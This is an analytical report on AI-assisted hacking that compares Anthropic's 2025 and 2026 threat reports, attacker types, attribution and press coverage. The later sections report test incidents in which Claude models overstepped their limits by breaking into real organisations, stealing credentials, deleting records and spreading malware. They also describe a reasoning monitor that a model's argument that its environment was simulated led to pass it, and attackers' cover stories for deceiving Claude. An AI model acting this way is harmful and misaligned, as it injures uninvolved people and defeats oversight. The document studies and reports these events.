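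It is safer to treat 17 as the number of organisations that GTG-2002 attacked, though news stories often give it as the number extorted. The roughly 30 organisations in the GTG-1002 case and the 50 in the GTG-10007 case are targets, and most have no known breach. Anthropic gives numbers for both targets and breaches only in the GTG-50029 case, which had 42 targets and at least 14 breaches.

The hacktivist breached about 33% of its targets, GTG-1002 at most 13% (if it broke into four organisations) and GTG-10007 4 to 6%. The hacktivist's higher rate does not show that it was more skilled than the other two. GTG-10007's scans automatically kept adding organisations to its target list, which lowers its rate. The hacktivist had a much narrower set of targets, and at least four of them had the same flaw in their website software.

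The times are also hard to compare. GTG-2002's month covers attacks on 17 organisations, while the three hours cover one company and start from a working login. Faster isn't always better for the attacker either. An extortionist wants to finish quickly, but a spy who can still read a ministry's email after nine months has probably done well.

### Direct victims and reach through suppliers

The fairest comparison is between people who worked alone. GTG-2002 attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month in 2025, and GTG-50029 broke into at least 14 in a month in 2026. Whether the later hacker did better depends on how many of GTG-2002's attacks succeeded, since 14 break-ins is slightly fewer than 17 but almost three times as many as, say, five. The lone hacker in Gambit Security's Mexican case broke into nine agencies, which doesn't suggest a rise either.

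Anthropic's September 2026 report describes "dozens of victims handled in parallel by individual operators". But the hacktivist is the only lone operator in the hacking section with a published number of breaches, and that number is 14, just over one dozen. The phrase is accurate only if "victims" includes organisations that were targeted but not breached, or the customers of breached suppliers.

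Among the espionage groups, GTG-20006 broke into about three times as many organisations as GTG-1002. But it was active for at least five months, whereas Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 within weeks, so the later group may have broken into fewer organisations per month.

Attackers did make more use of suppliers to reach their targets. None of Anthropic's hacking cases from 2025 resembles the two supplier breaches in the table, and other groups also used suppliers in 2026. GTG-20006 reached hotel guests through Wi-Fi companies, GTG-50029 attacked software companies that serve political organisations, and GTG-50020 took keys for several AI providers from a single company.

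This makes any total of victims almost meaningless. The breach at one software supplier exposed thousands of organisations, more than all the other victims in the table combined, so it alone would cause an enormous jump in a graph of victims per report. The harm to each organisation is also likely to differ. If an intruder breaks into a clinic's booking supplier, the clinic may lose its appointment records, but the intruder can't necessarily read the clinic's email or payroll, as GTG-2002 might have done.

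### From hospitals to ministries and AI companies

The best-known victims of 2025 were healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. In 2026 they were foreign ministries, drone makers, software suppliers, political parties and AI companies. Much of the difference comes from which attackers Anthropic caught and chose to write about, so it doesn't necessarily show a move towards more strategic targets.

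GTG-2002 hit hospitals because its scans found them, and a Russian intelligence service would want Ukrainian drone technology with or without Claude. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly considers AI unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally. It thinks AI is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them work on a larger scale.

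Many of the older types of target remain. GTG-10007's list of about fifty organisations included some in healthcare. Government bodies were among the targets in August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026, and GTG-2002 had already stolen export-controlled documents from a defence contractor. GTG-1002 had attacked technology companies before the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did, though it wanted the companies' own secrets rather than their customers' data.

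Political parties, think tanks, media organisations and AI companies are new targets among the hacking cases. The AI companies are the only group of targets that attackers clearly chose because of AI. GTG-10007's research into security products is also new. This research does not appear in any count of targets because the group bought or downloaded nothing from its eventual victims while doing it.

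Attackers also seem to have become more interested in particular people, and a count of organisations shows almost none of this change. Claude's plans for GTG-2002 included blackmailing an organisation's larger donors, but mainly to make more money from a theft that had already happened. In 2026, GTG-20006 went after the WhatsApp conversations of former Ukrainian officials and, according to Anthropic, also targeted individuals connected with American foreign policy. The hacktivist's main product was a tool for looking people up by name.

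### Which types of attacker are new

State-linked spies, lone extortionists and sellers of criminal software were all present in 2025. The French-speaking operator's shop for stolen payment cards also had a predecessor, an AI-assisted card shop that Anthropic described among the fraud cases in August 2025.

The September 2026 report adds several types of hacker to the series:

- a hacktivist, whose motive was political
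- suspected affiliates of an established extortion group
- criminals who specialised in stealing or reselling access to AI
- a team that included two students and had no known employer
- spies with a link to Russia (the Russian-speaking malware developer of 2025 had no reported link to the state)

These types of attacker are new to Anthropic's reports but may not be new to hacking with AI. A hacktivist may have used Claude in 2025 without Anthropic noticing, or without Anthropic finding the activity remarkable enough to publish.

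The hacking section of the September 2026 report describes nobody like the beginner who was building malware in March 2025. Novices surely still ask Claude for malware, but they are no longer notable.

Anthropic also says that the operators come from "a widening set of countries", but its published hacking cases offer little evidence of this. The 2025 cases involved Chinese and North Korean groups, a seller based in Britain and a Russian-speaking developer. The 2026 cases involved speakers of Chinese, Russian, Ukrainian and French. The second list is different but not clearly longer, and language is only a rough guide to country. Anthropic may have had unpublished cases in mind.

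### Has the November 2025 method spread to every class of attacker?

Anthropic ended its November 2025 report by predicting that the techniques it described would "proliferate across the threat landscape". Ten months later, the company wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated".

That way of working combined orchestration with human approval of the main steps. Anthropic's September 2026 report names three classes of hacker, and at least one actor in each worked in much the same way: GTG-10007 among the suspected spies, GTG-50020 among the criminals, and GTG-50029, the only politically motivated hacker.

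The claim that the method has reached every class of attacker is true but weak, because it requires only one user in each class, and one of the three classes has only one member. The method need not be common in any of them. The June 2026 study of banned accounts suggests that most attackers were not running whole intrusions this way.

"Spread" also suggests that later groups learned the method from GTG-1002, but Anthropic offers no evidence of that. Anthropic says the September cases were not connected to one another. Some of the groups downloaded free software built for security testers, who have their own reasons to automate break-ins. Several attackers could easily have had the same idea once models were good enough to make it work.

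Outside evidence supports the broader claim that many kinds of attacker use such software. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using a framework called Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. CrowdStrike's count is much better evidence of spread than Anthropic's six groups.

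### Can sophistication still identify an attacker?

CyberScoop explains that investigators used to suspect a government when an intrusion was very sophisticated, and amateurs or petty criminals when it was crude. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

Anthropic had already made this claim in August 2025, before the GTG-1002 campaign, when it wrote that the usual assumptions about skilled attackers and complex attacks "no longer hold". It based this mainly on GTG-2002, whose operator seems to have known a good deal about hacking. The 2026 cases are better evidence. In one, a lone hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, something investigators might once have taken as a sign of a well-funded team.

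Anthropic writes that states and individuals now have access to "the same set of advanced capabilities" and differ mainly in intent. The cases show that the gap has narrowed, but not that it has closed. GTG-20006 ran the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, while the hacktivist, GTG-50029, mostly broke into websites. The hacktivist did far more in a month than one person normally could have, but with less advanced attacks. An investigator who sees something like the hotel attacks still has good reason to suspect a government first.

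Investigators also have other signals, so losing this one would matter less than it might seem. The published attributions of GTG-20006 and GTG-1002 rest on the attackers' habits, methods and targets, and none relies on the attackers' skill to rule out other suspects.

AI may weaken some of the other signals too. Anthropic warned in August 2025 that attribution gets harder when code reflects a model's style instead of its author's. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. Groups would also be harder to tell apart if they all downloaded Artex, because their tools would look alike.

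Investigators would then have to rely more on what attackers want, which can be uncertain. In the case of GTG-10007, Anthropic could read much of what the group's members asked Claude to do, yet the published evidence doesn't establish whom they were working for, and a victim who sees only the intrusion would know far less.

### What Anthropic's series leaves out

Anthropic appears to have changed how it chooses cases. In its first report, it said it had picked examples because they illustrated emerging trends, and called them "representative of broader patterns" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models*, 2025). In September 2026, Anthropic said its cases were the most notable and novel it had found, rather than typical misuse.

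Even if attackers had behaved the same way in both years, a report of representative cases followed by one of the most striking cases would give the impression that things had got worse. The difference in selection was probably smaller than the wording suggests, since Anthropic wouldn't have published dull cases in 2025 either. But it is still a reason not to treat the change from camera passwords to drone makers as a measurement of how much attacks changed.

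The November 2025 report covers one operation that lasted a few weeks. The September 2026 report draws on nine months of activity, so it unsurprisingly includes more kinds of attacker.

Martin points out that the September report gives no broader figures on how much misuse Anthropic is detecting. Yearly counts of accounts banned for hacking, and of operations in which agents worked inside a victim's network, would show whether notable cases are becoming more common or whether the cases are only becoming more notable. The June study comes closest to providing such totals, but its 832 accounts are also a selection.

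Even these totals would partly reflect how well Anthropic searches. After GTG-2002, the company began building a classifier for that type of extortion. After GTG-1002, it started work on early detection of autonomous attacks. By June 2026 it was developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many steps by themselves, as Guru and colleagues describe. Each effort targeted the kind of misuse that had just alarmed the company. Anthropic should therefore have found more agents in 2026 than in 2025 even if attackers used them equally often in both years.

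Better safeguards could also lower the figures, because attackers who expect Anthropic to catch them may move to another model and no longer appear in its reports. In August and November 2025, Anthropic wrote that its cases probably reflected patterns across all the most advanced models. That is a sensible guess, but Anthropic can't check it because it sees only the use of Claude.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

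On 24 November 2026, three NCSC officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Their post concerns attackers who use software made for security testing against real organisations. Johnson reports that the consequences for victims ranged from outages to compromised systems.

The NCSC hears from victims, so its evidence does not depend on which AI model an attacker used. The NCSC also agrees with Anthropic on several details. The attackers ran their software on cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers, and PentAGI, which Anthropic had found in use, is one of the six frameworks it names.

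The officials are more restrained than Anthropic about what AI adds. They say that the weaknesses are all familiar and that the agents' tools give a typical attacker nothing new, according to Martin. They think the software helps because it is quick, thorough, cheap and learns immediately from its failures. This fits Anthropic's argument about costs much better than its suggestion that individuals now have the powers of a state. The NCSC and Anthropic are also looking at different attackers, since the NCSC describes what organisations commonly report and Anthropic describes its most striking cases.

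The rise began just after the period covered by Anthropic's September report, so it doesn't confirm that attacks were already increasing then. News reports from the autumn suggest that any earlier increase was modest. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in attacks in the coming months, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly found flaws.

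These statements are compatible with the NCSC's later finding. If hackers who used to work by hand switch to agents, AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same. The NCSC's evidence is also biased. Its officials say the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so victims may notice and report these attacks more often than quieter ones.

By December there were signs that the total number of attacks was rising too. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reported that some security firms could not keep up and that some people blamed AI, though others disagreed.

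Cases from other investigators help test Anthropic's account of how attackers work. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in, without saying how. Loui said in the talk that Johnson covered that the agent had found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. That is about as fast as the break-in Anthropic used as an example for GTG-1002.

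Researchers at OALABS documented a campaign against several organisations by an attacker whom Teiss' *Claude attacks expose rise of autonomous hacking* calls relatively low-skilled. The attacker used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for reconnaissance, writing code and going through stolen data. The case supports Anthropic's claim that AI helps less skilled people, and the judgement about skill came from outside Anthropic. It also shows that one company's view can be incomplete, because Anthropic would not have seen what the attacker did with Codex.

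The hacker who broke into the nine Mexican agencies also combined Claude with an OpenAI model. That campaign fell largely within the period of the September report, but none of the six groups in that report's hacking section matches it. It is missing from the whole series, although it had more confirmed break-ins than GTG-1002. Anthropic may have left it out because Gambit Security had already made it public, or because it did not seem novel enough.

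## What commentators said, and what Risky Business meant by "again"

On 11 September 2026, the day after Anthropic published its threat report, a security newsletter ran the headline "Anthropic agents went hacking again". The lead story was about a test in which Claude entered an outsider's computer, with no criminal or spy involved. Anyone who had just read about Russian spies and ShinyHunters could easily think the headline referred to them.

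Risky Business, which publishes the newsletter, began in February 2007 as a weekly podcast on information security. Patrick Gray runs the company and presents the main podcast with co-hosts such as Adam Boileau and James Wilson. Catalin Cimpanu, the news editor, writes the newsletter.

### A "big deal" in November 2025

Risky Business took Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 spying campaign seriously. Boileau and Gray, in *Anthropic's AI APT report is a big deal*, discussed it in episode 815 of the podcast. (An APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is a skilled and patient hacking group, usually one that works for a state.)

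The show notes link to Anthropic's full report and to two sceptical articles, a CyberScoop story on how much human work the campaign needed and an Ars Technica story on researchers who questioned the 90% figure. Boileau and Gray therefore seem to have known about the dispute when they chose their title. The notes don't explain the choice. The "big deal" could be the spying, Claude's share of the work or Anthropic's decision to publish, so the title doesn't show that they accepted the 80–90% figure.

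### What happened "again"

Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Anthropic agents went hacking again* that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of Claude hacking a real target during a test. "Again" refers to three earlier evaluation incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Wilson, Boileau and Gray had covered those in *Oops! Claude's accidental hacking spree* (episode 847). They wrote that such sprees had "the world's media freaking out", but that they found it all "pretty funny".

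Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents on 9 September and its threat report on 10 September, so stories about the two appeared almost together. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) also covered the fourth incident, on the day the threat report came out.

Cimpanu's lead story does not discuss the threat report. Neither the topic list for the newsletter's audio edition nor Risky Business's descriptions of its November podcasts mention it. The newsletter went out when it was still the evening of 10 September in the United States, which left little time to read a 154-page report. The newsletter then took a break until 21 September.

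### The four incidents

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the security company Irregular. In this common kind of security test, a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because such tests are meant to measure what a model can do.

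Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

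| Model | What it did | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's computer, collected login details, changed settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up the amount of text it was allowed to process |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took login details and user data, and deleted records | None of the four runs stopped because the company was real |
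| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen logins to enter a security company's database | PyPI, the public site that hosted the package, removed it after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Opus 4.6 incident, the one in Cimpanu's headline, began when the model accidentally made its practice target unreachable, which left the exercise impossible to solve. It tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. According to the account Muncaster quotes, the model tried to give up seven more times. It then looked for other routes, reached the internet and found the outsider's computer, which it described as part of the exercise.

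"Went hacking" fairly describes the result, but Cimpanu also writes that the agent "escaped", which is less accurate. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, whereas Claude used a connection that should have been closed.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring because the first search had missed one, but the result still depends on Claude's ability to recognise its own misconduct in a transcript.

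### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it mistook them for simulations.

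By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this argument. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now saw two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", or reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw. When the signs that it was on the real internet were clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to say that the system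 was real. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but did so less well during a task that gave it a reason to ignore them.

The new analysis also weakened the most encouraging finding from July, when Anthropic reported that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped on its own after identifying the target as real. In most of the September reruns, the same model continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

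Cimpanu reports that Anthropic blames alignment problems for all four incidents. This is slightly overstated, since the company had examined only the first three in depth. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet.

Meta's experience supports the point about the test environment. According to Risky Business' *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had also hacked an outside company during a test at Irregular, and Meta too blamed a misconfiguration. The open connection made the attacks possible, but the models' own behavior was also a cause.

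### Who wanted the harm, who is responsible and what would help

In a case of misuse, somebody wants to harm a real victim. GTG-2002 wanted ransoms, and GTG-20006 wanted the emails of Ukrainian officials. In the evaluation incidents, Anthropic told Claude to attack a target that was meant to be fictional, and Claude hacked real organisations that nobody wanted it to hack. These incidents show that Claude can harm people whom no user meant to harm. They are not examples of an AI deciding to become a criminal, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

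A person who misuses Claude is mainly responsible for the result, though Anthropic may share the blame if its safeguards were poor. The evaluation incidents had no attacker to blame. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but notes that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection and watched the tests more closely. The legal position is less clear, and the notes to Wilson and colleagues' episode link to a Wired story whose headline says nobody knows whether the AI companies' hacking sprees are illegal.

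Responsibility is harder to assign when somebody else runs the test. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, disclosed that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked outsiders during one of its tests. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 malicious actions. For example, it emailed malware to two people and used fake accounts to pressure software developers into accepting malicious code. Anthropic does not include this incident in its count of four.

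Risky Business wrote that neither AI company was at fault and that AISI had failed to monitor the models in real time. AISI accepted the criticism about monitoring. A tester should watch a dangerous model closely, but the developer is still responsible for how it behaves. The case for clearing Anthropic also weakened in September, when the company found that Mythos 5 was more likely than any other model it tested to attack systems outside an exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

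The remedies differ too. Anthropic can ban a criminal's account, pass the details to the police and warn other companies, but none of that would have stopped the evaluation incidents. Better precautions would have been to check that the tests were cut off from the internet, tell Claude which systems were off limits and watch the runs as they happened. Training could also make Claude more willing to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, described changes to the company's monitoring and test environments and new requirements for outside testers.

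### What misuse and the incidents have in common

In both the misuse cases and the tests, Claude attacked real systems after someone gave it an innocent explanation. GTG-2002 claimed to be an authorised security tester, and GTG-1002's operators also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. In the tests, Anthropic unintentionally misled Claude by telling it that it had no internet access. If Claude tends to interpret evidence in favour of finishing a task, an attacker's cover story may not need to be very convincing. Anthropic has not shown that this happened in the misuse cases, but it would be worth testing.

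When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This gives some reason for optimism. Criminals will try to keep such clues out of the conversation, but they can't always control what Claude finds inside a victim's network.

Some of the same safeguards could help with both problems. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped the three main incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Human attackers exploit much the same weakness when they use a cover story.

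Claude also used ordinary methods, getting into the organisations through weak passwords and other basic flaws. Similarly, many break-ins in the misuse cases began with an exposed login. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

The incidents also show that Claude can get into a real organisation without anyone choosing its next step. After the GTG-1002 report, some researchers doubted that agents could carry out a long attack without human help. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody sent Claude further instructions during it. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so others can check this. The incidents don't confirm the 80–90% figure, because the models had no safeguards against hacking and some were newer than those GTG-1002 could have used.

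Outsiders will probably learn more about the incidents than about most of the misuse cases. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and permission for staff to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

### How people received the threat report

Martin reported that security experts had largely applauded the September threat report, and quoted one by name, David Agranovich. Agranovich is a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google. He compared AI with commercial spyware, which also gave powerful tools to people who could never have built them.

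Agranovich also worried about how journalists would present the report. He predicted that some would write that criminals had used Claude for something terrible without mentioning that "the only reason we know" is that Anthropic investigated and stopped them. He expects companies to stop publishing such reports if they bring only bad publicity and no law requires them.

The headlines partly support him. In *Anthropic report*, a story for Axios, Basu (2026) listed five ways people had exploited Claude "for war, spying and repression". Anthropic appears in that headline as the source, but not as the company that stopped the activity. Vicens and Baptista, by contrast, began their Reuters story with Anthropic breaking up the attempts.

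Agranovich's point is fair for most of the hacking cases, but it needs qualifying for the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, which other companies had reported before Anthropic did, though without naming Claude. He built a team at Meta to do this kind of work, so he has a professional interest in it, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on that. An AI company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem to have a worse problem than one that doesn't look.

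Martin's only criticism is the lack of overall figures on misuse. The story credits Anthropic with analysing several campaigns in more depth than OpenAI does in similar reports. It names no critics, whereas several researchers publicly attacked Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 in November 2025.

The indicators of compromise probably account for part of the warmer reception, but opinion about AI hacking had also shifted over the summer. In August, Risky Business recalled that people had at first dismissed the AI companies' warnings about their most powerful models as marketing stunts. It thought the incidents "piling up" since then seemed to prove the warnings right. After weeks of reports about models accidentally breaking into real companies, readers would be less surprised that criminals could get models to do the same.

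### Real change, or familiar attacks done faster?

The strongest claims of a real change concern skill. CyberScoop opened its story by saying AI had removed the skill advantage that set state-sponsored hackers apart from lone criminals. Riley wrote in a headline that lone operators could now run "state-level" campaigns. Agranovich made a similar but more careful point in a comparison with spyware, claiming only that more people can now get powerful tools.

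Shao thought the main change was in the choice of victims. Criminals can attack less valuable companies without becoming as skilled as spies, but they need agents to make attacks much cheaper. Shao perhaps makes that sound too simple by calling some attacks "almost trivially easy". The hackers in Anthropic's cases often had working logins and had built or downloaded special software before the attacks that looked easy.

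Martin took a middle position, writing that the effect of malware that agents rebuild after detection "could be dramatic". Martin also cites a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI would transform hacking within months. But Martin adds that AI is not replacing the usual ways of breaking in. Attackers still rely on phishing, stolen logins, exposed services and software flaws.

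Anthropic partly agrees with those who see the attacks as familiar. In its threat report, Anthropic says many commentators worry about AI producing exploits on a large scale. It considers this a danger but sees more risk in AI helping at every stage of an attack, so that hackers can work faster and reach more systems with fewer resources. Officials at Britain's NCSC take a similar view but put more stress on familiar weaknesses.

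In August, Risky Business summarised research from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. Cisco Talos found that hackers were using AI more, but that the effect on victims still typically varied with the attacker's skill. This is evidence against CyberScoop's claim that the advantage of skill has gone. It fits Shao's argument better, because a mediocre hacker can still do a lot of damage to a company with weak defences.

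Familiar attacks can also cause a crisis if enough people carry them out. The title of episode 859 of the Risky Business podcast, from November 2026, was about Artex, the attack framework that the FBI had warned about. The episode's description says that everyone was using it "to hack the planet" and that the situation had "the makings of an actual crisis". It also says that the wave of breaches had used up the world's supply of specialists who help victims recover. Risky Business had found Claude's accidental hacking funny in August, but it was much more worried by November, when people were deliberately using AI tools to attack real victims.
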